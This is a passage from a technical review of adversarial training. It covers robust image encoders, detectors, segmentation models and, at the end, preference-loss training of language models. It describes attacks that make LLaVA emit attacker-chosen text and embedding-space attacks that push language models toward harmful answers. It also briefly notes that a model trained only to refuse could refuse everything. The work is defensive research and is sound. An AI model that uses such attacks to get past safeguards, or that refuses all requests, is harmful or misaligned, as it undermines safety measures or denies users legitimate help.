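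With its original encoder, LLaVA answered 74.5% of questions about clean pictures correctly. Swapping in encoders trained with a 4/255 budget, without retraining anything else, lowered this to 68.3% for FARE and 63.2% for TeCoA. Under attack at 4/255, accuracy was 0.0% with the original encoder, 30.5% with FARE and 31.7% with TeCoA. FARE did better than TeCoA on captioning, scoring 102.4 against 88.3 on clean pictures and 40.9 against 35.3 under attack. The original encoder scored 115.5 on clean pictures and 3.1 under attack.

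Schlarmann and colleagues also tried to make LLaVA output a sentence of the attacker's choice, such as advice to sell stocks. With 10,000 steps and a perturbation budget of 4/255, the attack succeeded in all 150 attempts against the original encoder and in none against either encoder trained at that budget. Attacks with only 500 steps were far less successful. Neither training method protects the language model from attacks through text.

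### A limit on how far each clean embedding may move

FARE controls clean embeddings only indirectly, through the worst-case distance. In *LORE*, Khodabandeh, Afzali and colleagues (2025) found that FARE's clean accuracy drops sharply early in fine-tuning, particularly with training budgets of 8/255 or more. In their experiments, adding a fixed-weight penalty on the movement of the clean embedding improved clean accuracy but greatly reduced robustness.

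LORE instead sets a limit. It minimises FARE's loss subject to

$$\|\phi(x)-\phi_0(x)\|_2^2\ \le\ \rho\,\|\phi_0(x)\|_2^2\qquad\text{for almost every image }x$$

where ρ sets how much relative movement is acceptable. With ρ = 0.1, an embedding of length 10 may move by at most 3.2. To enforce the limit, LORE adds the amount by which an image exceeds it to the loss, multiplied by a weight λ(x) that a small second network computes from the original embedding. Each round of training has three steps:

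1. Attack a batch of images with PGD, as in FARE.
2. Update the encoder, possibly several times, on FARE's loss plus the weighted excess.
3. Update the second network once, so that λ(x) rises for images beyond the limit and falls for images within it.

Images whose embeddings stay close to the originals therefore leave the encoder free to become more robust, while images whose embeddings have drifted pull it back toward the originals. Khodabandeh and colleagues found that varying the weight by image worked significantly better than using one weight for all.

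On a smaller version of CLIP, with training perturbations of up to 4/255, LORE averaged 50.2% clean accuracy across 13 datasets, compared with 44.7% for FARE and 64.0% for the original model. Under attack at 4/255, LORE scored 22.5% and FARE 18.2%. The gap in clean accuracy was much wider on DINOv2, an image encoder trained without text. With training perturbations of up to 8/255, a small DINOv2 model kept 75.1% clean accuracy on ImageNet with LORE and 55.1% with FARE. LORE was also more robust under attack at 8/255, scoring 13.7% compared with 8.1% for FARE.

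The gain in robustness is surprising because the limit only rules out some of the encoders that FARE could have reached. Khodabandeh and colleagues think the limit steers training away from poor local minima. Extra encoder updates for each attacked batch may also contribute.

The limit guarantees little, because at ρ = 0.1 the bound still allows a cosine similarity to change by 0.63, enough to overturn almost any classification. The limit also applies only to training images. On satellite images, LORE's clean accuracy was 17.7%, compared with 46.1% for the original model.

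### Finding similar images

Retrieval compares an image with other images, rather than with text as in classification. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) tested robust encoders on finding photographs of the same Oxford or Paris landmark as a query image (*Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*). They used a budget of 4/255 both to train the encoders and to attack the query. The scores are mean average precision in per cent.

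| Encoder | Oxford, clean | Oxford, attacked | Paris, clean | Paris, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 44.7 | 0.9 | 74.6 | 2.4 |
| TeCoA | 34.1 | 32.1 | 58.8 | 57.4 |
| FARE | 42.2 | 33.4 | 64.1 | 58.6 |

FARE lost 2.5 points of clean performance on Oxford and 10.5 on Paris, much less than TeCoA, and was slightly more robust. The attack probably overstates the robustness of both methods, because it moves the query's embedding as far as possible in any direction without targeting the stored images that would make the result wrong. FARE trains against a similar attack. Each collection also has only 70 queries.

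Robust training improved clean results in one task, where the encoder had to predict which of two pictures people had judged more similar to a third. The original CLIP agreed with people 87.2% of the time, FARE's version 90.6% and TeCoA's 92.3%. The FARE versions of DINO and DINOv2 also agreed with people more often than the originals did. Under attack, the three CLIP encoders scored 0.0%, 74.3% and 81.9%. Croce and colleagues suggest that adversarial training suppresses features that people do not notice, which would help wherever human judgement is the standard.

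### Do labels and captions help?

Two papers from 2026 bring text back into the training. In *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that fine-tuning should resemble CLIP's original training. Their method, AdvFLYP, trains on a million web images with their captions and no class labels. The loss trains the encoder to match each attacked image with its own caption among all those in the batch. Because the loss also matches each caption against all the images, PGD has to perturb the whole batch together.

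AdvFLYP can also include two penalties, one limiting movement of the attacked image's embedding and the other limiting changes in how it matches the captions. Both compare the new model's output on the attacked image with its own output on the clean image and with the original model's output on the attacked image. Unlike this second comparison, FARE's uses the original model's output on the clean image, so it never pulls the new model towards an embedding that the attack has distorted.

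Averaged over 14 datasets, the embedding penalty raised clean accuracy from 54.3% to 57.5% and left accuracy under AutoAttack at 35%. The matching penalty raised accuracy under AutoAttack to 37.4% but slightly lowered clean accuracy. With both penalties, AdvFLYP reached 55.8% clean accuracy and 37.7% under AutoAttack.

In the same comparison, FARE had the best clean accuracy of all the trained models, 59.5%, but only 21.0% accuracy under AutoAttack. This conflicts with other results for FARE. Khodabandeh and colleagues also trained it on ImageNet with a budget of 1/255, using the same size of CLIP model, and ten of their test collections appear in both papers. Averages over those ten give a very different picture:

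| Training | Results from | Original model, clean | Trained model, clean | Trained model, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FARE | Xing and colleagues | 62.8 | 60.3 | 22.1 |
| AdvFLYP, both penalties | Xing and colleagues | 62.8 | 56.7 | 39.2 |
| FARE | Khodabandeh and colleagues | 65.8 | 61.8 | 38.1 |
| LORE | Khodabandeh and colleagues | 65.8 | 62.5 | 41.2 |

The two groups tested somewhat differently. The original model's scores differ by three points between the papers, and Xing and colleagues used the full AutoAttack while Khodabandeh and colleagues used only its first two attacks. These differences are unlikely to explain why FARE scored 16 points lower under attack in Xing and colleagues' paper. A more likely cause is that they used only two attack steps in training. Compared with FARE's higher score, captions give no clear advantage in robustness, and they reduce clean accuracy more.

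The evidence against TeCoA is stronger because Xing and colleagues trained it with the same attack as AdvFLYP. AdvFLYP without penalties beat TeCoA by about three points on both clean and attacked images. Part of the benefit comes from the variety of the web images. When Xing and colleagues trained on ImageNet images with generated captions, robustness still improved over earlier methods, but by less.

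Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP*, keep the class labels but object to the short sentences that represent them. They attacked images of six kinds of animal to lower each image's similarity to "a photo of a" followed by the class name, and succeeded every time. But for 35% of the images, similarity to a fuller description of the animal did not fall, and for some it rose. This suggests that the attacks exploit the wording of one sentence, although a lower similarity does not necessarily produce a wrong answer, since that also depends on the other classes.

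SAFT has a language model write many descriptions of each class and discards those that don't match the class's meaning. The attacker then lowers an image's average similarity to the remaining descriptions. On 15 datasets that the model had not trained on, SAFT's average robust accuracy was at least 3.85 points higher than that of earlier methods, and its clean accuracy was the second highest.

The disagreement comes partly from different goals. Class labels identify which differences between images matter for classification, so they help most on classes like those in training. A label-free loss preserves what the original encoder had learned, which matters more when a system such as LLaVA uses the encoder. Neither 2026 method aims to keep its embeddings close enough to the original ones for LLaVA to use them as they are.

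### Adding a ranking loss for place recognition

None of these losses contains a ranking, but ARAFT, the place-recognition method of Kira and colleagues, combines FARE's loss with a ranking loss. They fine-tuned two models, SuperVLAD and BoQ, both built on DINOv2. Before fine-tuning, an attack of just 1/255 on the query lowered Recall@1 to 0.2% or less on all four test collections.

The loss for a clean query x and its attacked version x′ is

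$$L_{\text{clean}}+L_{\text{rank}}\big(f_\theta(x')\big)+\|f_\theta(x')-f_0(x)\|_2^2$$

The first term is the models' original training loss, which pulls embeddings of the same place together and pushes embeddings of different places apart. Here it applies only to clean images. The last term is the embedding-distance penalty.

The ranking loss compares the attacked query with one positive and five negatives. The positive is the photograph of the same place farthest from the query in the batch, and the negatives are the nearest photographs of other places. Protecting the closest positive would be enough for a correct result, but if the loss used that one instead, many queries would stop contributing to training once it was safe.

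Write q for the attacked query's embedding, p for the positive and $n_j$ for the negatives. ARAFT replaces the count of negatives closer than p with a soft rank:

$$\tilde r=1+\sum_{j=1}^{5}\sigma\!\left(\frac{d(q,p)-d(q,n_j)}{\tau}\right),\qquad \tau=0.05$$

The logistic function σ is close to 1 for a negative much closer than the positive and close to 0 for one much farther away. Suppose the positive is at distance 0.60 and the negatives are at 0.50, 0.65, 0.80, 0.90 and 1.00. The true rank is 2 because one negative is closer than the positive. The two nearest negatives contribute 0.88 and 0.27, the third 0.02 and the others almost nothing. Adding these to 1 gives a soft rank of 2.17.

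The loss then penalises soft ranks above 1.5, halfway between first and second place:

$$L_{\text{rank}}=4\tau^2\log\!\left(1+e^{(\tilde r-1.5)/\tau}\right)$$

In the example, this is 0.13. If training brings the positive to 0.45, the soft rank falls to 1.29 and the loss to 0.0001. The factor 4τ² keeps the gradient with respect to any one negative's distance at most 1.

The soft rank provides little gradient on badly ranked queries. When a positive is 0.3 farther away than a negative, the logistic function is nearly flat, so that negative contributes about 1% of the maximum gradient. The embedding-distance penalty can still correct such a query because its gradient grows with the distance from the original embedding.

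During training, the attack takes five PGD steps, and its budget rises gradually to 4/255. As with hardness, the attack maximises the difference between distances without applying a hinge.

### Choosing a checkpoint within a clean-accuracy limit

Clean accuracy and robustness both change during fine-tuning, so the result depends on which checkpoint the developer keeps. Before the experiments, Kira and colleagues decided to allow clean Recall@1 to drop by at most five points. They tested the model on 2,000 validation queries every three epochs. Of the checkpoints within this limit, they kept the one with the highest average Recall@1 under attacks of 2/255 and 4/255.

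The baseline for ARAFT is plain adversarial training with the same clean loss, attack, positives and schedule. The baseline has no embedding-distance penalty, and its ranking loss is a hinge on the nearest negative instead of the soft rank.

| Validation result | SuperVLAD | BoQ |
|---|---|---|
| ARAFT, best robust score within 5 points | 47.3 | 55.3 |
| Clean points lost by that checkpoint | 4.6 | 4.7 |
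| Plain training, best within 5 points | No checkpoint | No checkpoint |
| Plain training, best within 10 points | 21.7 | 28.7 |
| Clean points lost when plain training passes ARAFT | 14.3 | 13.0 |
| Plain training, best without a limit | 56.1 | 58.3 |

Plain training thus had to lose about three times as much clean accuracy as ARAFT to overtake it. The settings for BoQ came directly from SuperVLAD, so ARAFT's success is less likely to depend on careful tuning to one model.

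The plain method might have done better with other settings, though. Kira and colleagues tried two learning rates for it, but did not reduce its training budget or the weight of its ranking loss. Either change could have produced a model that stayed within the five-point limit but was less robust.

### Results on new places

Without the limit, the most robust checkpoints had the following average Recall@1 on the four test collections. ARAFT's most robust checkpoint was also its best within the limit.

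| Model and training | Clean | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperVLAD, original | 84.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| SuperVLAD, plain | 61.7 | 46.4 | 32.0 |
| SuperVLAD, ARAFT | 71.9 | 46.1 | 22.8 |
| BoQ, original | 87.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| BoQ, plain | 63.4 | 47.2 | 31.6 |
| BoQ, ARAFT | 74.3 | 49.8 | 26.0 |

At an attack budget of 2/255, the methods were about equally robust, and ARAFT kept over ten points more clean accuracy. At 4/255, the budget used in training, plain training was more robust by 9.2 points on SuperVLAD and 5.6 on BoQ. It was also more robust at 8/255, where ARAFT had little robustness left. The better method therefore depends on the attack a developer expects. The usual checks for gradient masking found no sign of it on SuperVLAD, but they did not include gradient-free attacks.

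The five-point limit did not always hold outside the validation cities. On Pitts30k, which contains street views of Pittsburgh, ARAFT lost 1.6 and 2.5 points of clean accuracy with the two models. On MSLS, whose images come from the same source as the validation images but show other cities, it lost 9.4 points with both. It lost 17 to 24 points on SPED and Nordland, where the season or the light changes between the query and the stored photograph.

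To see how much of this drop comes from fine-tuning itself, Kira and colleagues trained a copy of SuperVLAD on the same images without attacks. The copy lost 6.5 points on Nordland, where ARAFT lost 17.0, and 1.8 on SPED, where ARAFT lost 21.1, so most of the drop comes from training for robustness. Like FARE's loss, the penalty preserves embeddings only for images similar to those in training, which here show city streets. The penalty needs no labels, so Kira and colleagues propose also applying it to unlabelled photographs from the place where the system will run, but they have not tested this.

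### Which part of ARAFT does the work?

Kira and colleagues changed parts of ARAFT on SuperVLAD. The table gives the validation robust score, then clean Recall@1 and Recall@1 at 4/255 on two test collections.

| Version | Robust score | MSLS | Nordland |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARAFT | 47.3 | 59.4 / 14.8 | 68.7 / 3.7 |
| Penalty doubled | 44.3 | 60.4 / 11.8 | 71.0 / 3.4 |
| Closest positive | 42.1 | 60.4 / 10.3 | 70.4 / 2.4 |
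| Closest positive, hinge | 42.1 | 59.7 / 10.9 | 71.4 / 2.6 |
| Closest positive, no penalty | 50.8 | 50.0 / 19.8 | 58.0 / 8.0 |

The embedding-distance penalty preserves clean accuracy. Without it, no checkpoint stayed within the limit, and the most robust one lost 11.1 points of clean accuracy on validation. When training used the closest positive, adding the penalty raised clean Recall@1 on MSLS by ten points but nearly halved Recall@1 at 4/255. This trade-off explains why plain training does better against larger attacks.

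Using the hardest positive instead of the closest one raised the robust score by 5.2 points, well above the roughly one-point difference between repeated runs. It also improved robustness on all four test collections but lowered the clean score by 0.1 to 2.5 points.

With the closest positive, the soft rank had the same robust score as the simpler hinge. Kira and colleagues did not try the hinge with both the hardest positive and the penalty, so the soft rank might still help in that setting.

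In shorter runs of 12 epochs, again with the closest positive, robustness required training the whole network. With four or eight of DINOv2's layers frozen, the best robust score within the limit was 0.15, compared with 35.4 when all layers were trainable. Reducing the penalty to a tenth of its usual weight also lowered robustness, giving a score of 4.8.

Raising the penalty to ten times its usual weight still gave 30.7, although the penalty then far outweighed the ranking loss. Much of ARAFT's robustness may therefore come from the penalty, as it does in FARE. Kira and colleagues do not report a run with the clean loss and the penalty but no ranking loss, which would show how much the ranking loss adds.

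## What changes when one perturbation attacks many outputs at once?

The encoders in the previous section turn each image into a single embedding. An object detector returns a list of boxes, each with a position and a class, and a segmentation model assigns a class to every pixel. The attacker has only one perturbation per image, so a change that ruins one output may leave another unchanged or even improve it.

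### Two losses in one detector

A detector's backbone, usually a network pretrained for classification, extracts features from the image, and smaller modules turn the features into boxes. *Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector* (2022) writes the loss as a sum of two terms:

$$L_{\text{cls}}=-\sum_{i\ \text{matched}}\log p_i(c_i)-\sum_{i\ \text{unmatched}}\log p_i(\text{background}),\qquad L_{\text{loc}}=\sum_{i\ \text{matched}}\ell(\hat b_i,b_i)$$

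A matched box is one that overlaps a real object. The first term is cross-entropy, where the target is the object's class $c_i$ for a matched box and "background" for every other box. The second is a regression loss on the four numbers that specify a box's position and size. It behaves like squared error when the error is small, so its gradient is also zero at an exact fit.

The usual score for object detectors is mean average precision (mAP), the average precision for each class averaged over all classes. A detection counts as correct if it has the right class and its box overlaps the true box enough. The overlap is the intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, and the usual threshold is 0.5.

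Zhang and Wang (2019), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection*, found that attacking either the classification loss or the location loss also damages the other task, because both rely on the same backbone. But the two losses' input gradients differed in size and often had opposite signs at the same pixel. Suppose the classification gradient at three pixels is (0.5, −0.3, 0.2) and the location gradient is (−0.4, 0.6, 0.1). Their sum is (0.1, 0.3, 0.3), so a step that changes each pixel by 1 in the direction of the sum's sign raises all three. To first order, this increases the classification loss by 0.4 and the location loss by 0.3. A step of the same size would have increased the classification loss by 1.0 if it had targeted only that loss, or the location loss by 1.1 if it had targeted only location.

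Zhang and Wang therefore never attack the sum. For each training image, their method does the following:

1. Pick a random starting point within the budget.
2. From there, take one step of length ε that raises the classification loss and, separately, one that raises the location loss. Return both results to within the budget.
3. Compute the total loss on both images and keep the one with the higher total.
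4. Update the weights to lower the total loss on that image.

They tested it on PASCAL VOC, a collection of photographs covering 20 kinds of object, using the SSD detector and a perturbation budget of 8/255. The table gives mAP in per cent.

| Attack used in training | Clean | Classification attack | Location attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.1 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Classification loss | 46.7 | 21.8 | 32.2 |
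| Location loss | 51.9 | 23.7 | 26.5 |
| Sum of the two | 38.7 | 18.3 | 27.2 |
| Whichever raises the total more | 48.0 | 29.1 | 31.9 |

Training on attacks against the summed loss, the direct translation of the min-max problem, gave the lowest clean score and the least protection against the classification attack. This is probably not because the attack was weak. In the three-pixel example, the step on the sum raises the total loss by 0.7, compared with 0.5 for the single-task step on location and 0.1 for the one on classification.

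Two 2021 papers built on this result. *Robust and Accurate Object Detection via Adversarial Learning* also found that attacking the total loss worked no better than attacking classification alone, and adopted the rule of keeping one of the two attacks. *Class-Aware Robust Adversarial Training for Object Detection* pointed out that one task's loss can grow without limit and dominate the others. It capped each task's loss and balanced the classes so that the attack would harm all the objects in an image.

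### How much comes from the backbone?

The advantage of these rules disappeared in a harder test. Li, Chen and Hu (2023), in *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*, noticed that earlier evaluations had used PGD with a step size equal to the whole budget. They cut the step size to a quarter of the budget and took 20 steps. Under the classification attack, SSD then scored 19.6% when trained with Zhang and Wang's rule, 21.0% with the class-balanced version and 20.7% with plain training on the summed loss.

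The same test broke the defence in *Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector*, which includes a component that distinguishes attacked images from clean ones. Its published score under the classification attack was 41.5%, but the shorter steps reduced it to 0.7%, lower than an undefended detector's score. The component detected only large perturbations, so it missed an attack made of a series of small steps.

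Replacing the backbone helped far more than changing the attack rule. All the earlier defences had started from backbones pretrained on clean images. Li and colleagues started from one that had already undergone adversarial training on ImageNet, which is much larger than PASCAL VOC, and then trained the whole detector on attacks against the summed loss. They used a different detector, Faster R-CNN, with larger input images than SSD's, and added their changes one at a time:

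| Training on PASCAL VOC | Clean mAP (%) | Classification attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 80.4 | 0.1 |
| Ordinary backbone | 58.5 | 19.0 |
| Robust backbone | 64.7 | 29.0 |
| The same, backbone learning ten times more slowly | 67.9 | 31.1 |
| The same, with the AdamW optimiser | 69.7 | 32.2 |

The robust backbone accounts for 10 of the 13 points gained under attack and about half of the gain on clean images. With AdamW and the full learning rate, however, it lost most of this advantage, reaching only 54.2% on clean images and 21.2% under attack, little better than an ordinary backbone. Freezing the backbone gave 64.5% and 30.0%, so most of the benefit comes from leaving its features largely unchanged.

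The rest of the detector matters less than the backbone. On COCO, a larger dataset with 80 kinds of object, Li and colleagues trained three very different detectors with the same robust backbone. The detectors scored between 25.2% and 27.7% under the classification attack at a budget of 4/255. A newer, more robust backbone raised all three to about 32%. Shifting computation from the detection modules to the backbone brought the best of them to 33.3%, with 56.5% on clean images. An undefended Faster R-CNN scored 62.2% on clean images and 0.1% under attack.

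In *LipSSD*, Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026) revisited Zhang and Wang's method with an ℓ2 budget and found that much of its loss in clean performance was avoidable. Removing batch normalisation, which the original used, raised their SSD's clean mAP from 46.6% to 64.1% and improved robustness against all six attacks they tried. Batch normalisation had caused similar problems in contrastive training.

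They also propose a detector whose layers can amplify a change in the input only by a limited amount. Combined with Zhang and Wang's training, it did slightly worse than the ordinary SSD against the two attacks used in training, but better against the four others. When the attack tried to change objects' labels, the new detector scored 53.7% and the ordinary SSD 38.4%. The attack perturbations had a length of 5, about a third of the length of one that changes every value in such an image by 8/255.

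### Attacks that someone can print

An attacker can carry a printed patch or wear patterned clothes, but cannot change every pixel of a camera's image. In *PBCAT*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) train detectors to resist such attacks, again starting from a robust backbone. They place a square patch at a random position in about half of the objects' boxes, since a fixed position would reveal where the box is. They divide the patch into 64 smaller squares and perturb only the half with the largest gradients. They also perturb the rest of the image faintly, by up to 4/255.

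The table gives average precision for detecting people. The clean and patch scores are for photographs, and the clothing scores are for computer-generated people in real scenes.

| Training | Clean | Patch | Repeating pattern | Camouflage pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.2 | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Zhang and Wang's rule | 92.3 | 54.6 | 1.4 | 34.5 |
| Robust backbone, faint perturbations only | 95.9 | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
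| PBCAT | 95.4 | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

PBCAT never trained on clothing. A model trained only on patches scored just 1.6% against clothing with the repeating pattern and 0.8% against the camouflage. Adding the faint perturbation raised these scores to 24.9% and 19.5%, and choosing the squares by gradient produced most of the remaining gain. Training with much larger patches reduced robustness, perhaps because they hide too much of the object for the detector to learn anything.

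### Wasted effort in segmentation attacks

A segmentation model predicts a label for every pixel, so it makes far more predictions than a detector. A typical image has over 100,000 pixels, and the attacker wants to change the predicted label of every one. Pixel accuracy is the share of pixels labeled correctly. Mean IoU (mIoU) is the overlap between the predicted and true areas of each class, averaged over the classes.

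The obvious attack on a segmentation model raises the sum of the pixels' cross-entropy losses. Croce, Singh and Hein (2023), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*, explain why this works poorly. If p is the probability that the model gives a pixel's correct class, the gradient of cross-entropy with respect to that class's score has size 1 − p, so it is largest for pixels that are already badly wrong. Making them worse gains the attacker nothing, but they dominate the direction of each step. This problem doesn't arise in image classification, where the attack has only one prediction per image to change.

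One remedy is to mask the loss, counting only the pixels that are still correct. A masked attack can undo its own work, however, because nothing stops an ignored pixel from becoming correct again. Another is to replace cross-entropy with the Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Comparing the model's prediction with a distribution that gives the correct class all the probability, it works out to

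$$L_{\text{JS}}=\ln 2+\tfrac12\big[p\ln p-(1+p)\ln(1+p)\big]$$

This is 0 when p = 1 and never exceeds ln 2. Its gradient with respect to the correct class's score has size ½p(1 − p) ln((1 + p)/p), which vanishes as p approaches 0. With two classes, the three losses weight pixels as follows:

| Probability of the correct class | Pixel | Cross-entropy | Masked cross-entropy | JS divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
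| 0.9 | Correct | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.034 |
| 0.6 | Correct | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.118 |
| 0.1 | Wrong | 0.90 | 0 | 0.108 |
| 0.01 | Wrong | 0.99 | 0 | 0.023 |

Only the ratios within a column matter, because PGD uses only the sign of the total gradient. Under cross-entropy, the worst pixel counts ten times as much as the safest one. Under the JS divergence, the worst pixel counts about two thirds as much as the safest one, and the pixels closest to the decision boundary count most.

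A third loss targets mIoU. That score depends on all the test images together, so an attack on a single image cannot optimise it directly. But a class's IoU cannot exceed the share of its pixels that the model labels correctly. Croce and colleagues therefore divide each pixel's masked loss by the number of training pixels in its class, which makes rare classes count as much as common ones.

Their test, the Segmentation Ensemble Attack (SEA), runs all three losses for 300 steps each and keeps the most damaging results. Each run starts with twice the allowed budget and shrinks it in stages, because attacks that stayed within the budget throughout sometimes got stuck. On one robust model at a budget of 12/255, SegPGD, an earlier segmentation attack, reduced pixel accuracy to 45.3%, the JS attack to 38.6%, the masked attack to 31.5% and the whole ensemble to 28.1%. At 8/255, the JS attack was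 barely better than SegPGD (73.9% against 74.2%), and the ensemble reduced accuracy to 71.7%.

### A good attack loss can be a poor training loss

Croce and colleagues also tried these losses in adversarial training and saw no improvement over cross-entropy. The JS divergence gives almost no gradient to a pixel with p = 0.01, while cross-entropy gives it nearly the maximum. The small gradient helps the attacker but harms the learner, because the model most needs to correct such pixels. The attacker and the learner therefore need not use the same loss, as Robey and colleagues had argued for classifiers.

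Changing the starting point did improve training, as in detection. PIR-AT, the method of Croce and colleagues, initialises the backbone with a robust ImageNet classifier and the rest of the network at random. It then trains on PGD attacks that maximise ordinary cross-entropy, with a budget of 4/255. The next table compares PIR-AT with the same training from an ordinary backbone on PASCAL VOC. Each cell gives pixel accuracy, then mIoU, under the SEA attack.

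| Starting backbone | Epochs | PGD steps | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 50 | 2 | 93.4 / 77.4 | 2.6 / 0.1 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Robust | 50 | 2 | 92.9 / 75.9 | 86.7 / 60.8 | 50.2 / 21.0 |
| Ordinary | 300 | 2 | 93.1 / 76.3 | 86.5 / 59.6 | 44.1 / 16.6 |
| Ordinary | 50 | 5 | 91.9 / 73.1 | 86.7 / 59.0 | 65.3 / 28.2 |
| Robust | 50 | 5 | 92.7 / 75.2 | 88.6 / 64.9 | 71.7 / 34.6 |
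| Ordinary | 300 | 5 | 92.8 / 75.5 | 88.6 / 64.8 | 71.5 / 35.1 |

Training for 50 epochs with a robust backbone gave about the same result as 300 epochs with an ordinary one, so here the robust backbone mainly saves computation. This sixfold saving excludes the computation needed to make the ImageNet classifier robust, which other researchers had already done. In detection, by contrast, longer training from an ordinary backbone did not close the gap.

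An undefended model of the same design has a clean accuracy of 93.4% and a clean mIoU of 77.2%, so PIR-AT lost only 0.7 points of accuracy and 2.0 points of mIoU. On ADE20K, a harder dataset with many more classes, PIR-AT reached 70.5% accuracy and 31.7% mIoU on clean images, and 55.5% and 17.2% under attack at 4/255.

### Retesting the earlier defences

Before PIR-AT, the best-known defence for segmentation was DDC-AT, which attacks half of the images in each training batch. It had seemed to give robustness while barely reducing clean accuracy. *On Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models* (Halmosi and Jelasity, 2023) used stronger attacks to show that this apparent robustness came from gradient masking. SEA reduced one DDC-AT model's pixel accuracy to 0.2% at a perturbation budget of just 2/255.

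In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024) ran ten attacks on 22 defended models and kept the most successful result for each image. Whether a model looked robust could depend on the attack. On street scenes, one attack left a DDC-AT model with an mIoU of 45.3%, close to its clean score of 49.6%, while another reduced it to 0.6%.

They also calculated mIoU in two ways. The usual way pools the pixels of all the test images before computing each class's overlap. The alternative computes the overlap within each image and then averages over the images. Suppose a model finds all 9,000 pixels of a large bird in one photograph and misses all 1,000 pixels of a small bird in another. Pooling gives an IoU of 90% for birds, and averaging over the images gives 50%.

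The table shows both versions on PASCAL VOC, first for clean images and then under the ten attacks at 8/255. The first four models share one design, and the PIR-AT model uses a newer one.

| Training | Pooled mIoU | mIoU averaged over images |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 68.9 / 0.0 | 70.7 / 0.0 |
| DDC-AT | 67.5 / 0.0 | 69.3 / 0.0 |
| PGD on half of each batch | 66.7 / 0.1 | 68.5 / 0.1 |
| PGD on the whole batch | 24.3 / 5.4 | 37.0 / 11.4 |
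| PIR-AT | 72.1 / 32.8 | 74.1 / 13.2 |

In this design, the model became robust only when training attacked the whole batch, but this badly hurt its performance on clean images. Most of that loss is not visible in overall pixel accuracy. The model still labelled 79.3% of clean pixels correctly, but 74% of all pixels are background, so labelling every pixel as background would score almost as well. The model labelled 40.6% of the non-background pixels correctly.

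PIR-AT keeps 45% of its clean score when the pixels are pooled, but only 18% when each image counts equally. Halmosi and colleagues explain that the model stays accurate on large objects while the attacks erase small ones, and they conclude that even this model has very little robustness. This is harsh, because the model was trained with a budget of 4/255 and they tested it only at 8/255. Their extra attacks also made little difference. A larger PIR-AT model had a pixel accuracy of 70.6% under all ten attacks, compared with 71.0% in the original evaluation with SEA.

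Detectors show a similar weakness. In Li and colleagues' COCO experiments, Faster R-CNN with a robust backbone under the classification attack kept 55% of its clean average precision on large objects but only 37% on small ones.

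## How are losses that compare two answers made robust in language models?

A question to a chatbot has many acceptable answers, so developers often collect pairs of answers and record which one people prefer. A preference loss then trains a model to score the preferred answer above the rejected one.

### Losses built on a difference of scores

A reward model reads a prompt x and an answer and outputs a score R. Write y for the preferred answer and ŷ for the rejected one. The usual loss, as Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, give it, is

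$$-\log\sigma\big(R(x,y)-R(x,\hat y)\big)$$

where σ is the logistic function. Recommenders trained with BPR use the same form.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs no separate reward model. It scores an answer by how much more likely the language model $f_\theta$ makes it than a frozen copy $f_0$ of the original model does. The difference between the two scores is

$$h=\log\frac{f_\theta(y|x)}{f_0(y|x)}-\log\frac{f_\theta(\hat y|x)}{f_0(\hat y|x)}$$

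DPO minimises −log σ(βh), where β is a positive constant. A variant called identity preference optimisation (IPO) minimises (h − 1/(2β))², which gives h a fixed target.

All three losses depend only on a difference of scores, much as the triplet loss depends on a difference of distances. Unlike the triplet loss, the logistic losses have no flat region, but their gradient shrinks as the difference grows. The IPO loss has zero gradient at its target difference and rises beyond it, so an attacker who maximises it could make the model prefer the good answer even more strongly.

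Something similar to collapse can also happen with these losses. A reward model that gives every answer the same score has a loss of ln 2 (≈ 0.69) on every pair, and no attack can raise that loss. For a language model trained only to refuse harmful requests, the equivalent shortcut is to refuse every request.

### Attacking the prompt's embeddings

R2D2, an earlier adversarial training method for language models, searches for attack text during training, which takes 2,570 passes through the network for each example. Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, reduced this to 20 by perturbing the embeddings of the prompt's tokens (words or pieces of words). One round of their training works as follows:

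1. Take a harmful request x, a refusal y and a harmful answer ŷ.
2. Perturb each token's embedding, by a length of at most ε, with ten PGD steps that make ŷ more likely.
3. Update the weights so that, on the perturbed prompt, y becomes more likely and ŷ less likely.

The attacker aims for one particular harmful answer instead of maximising the learner's loss, which avoids the problem with IPO. Robey and colleagues proposed a similar separation of the attacker's and learner's losses for classifiers.

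The two versions of the method differ in the learner's loss. CAT uses an unlikelihood loss:

$$-\log f_\theta(y|x+\delta)+\log f_\theta(\hat y|x+\delta)$$

The second term can fall without limit as ŷ becomes less likely, so CAT largely stops rewarding decreases below a cut-off. CAT also trains on ordinary conversations, seven for every harmful request, to keep the model from refusing everything.

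CAPO uses the IPO loss and needs no ordinary conversations, because the loss already discourages the model from moving far from the original. Both versions need harmful requests, each paired with a safe and a harmful answer.

CAPO computes $f_\theta$ on the attacked prompt but $f_0$ on the clean one. Suppose the original model's log-probability for the refusal is 15 higher than for the harmful answer on the clean prompt, but 4 lower under attack. With β = 0.25, the IPO target is 2. Because CAPO computes $f_0$ on the clean prompt, the loss reaches zero when the new model's log-probability for the refusal is 15 + 2 = 17 higher under attack. If $f_0$ were computed on the attacked prompt, the loss would reach zero at a difference of −4 + 2 = −2, with the harmful answer still about seven times as likely as the refusal. Xhonneux and colleagues chose the clean prompt because using the attacked prompt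 for both models made DPO training unstable.

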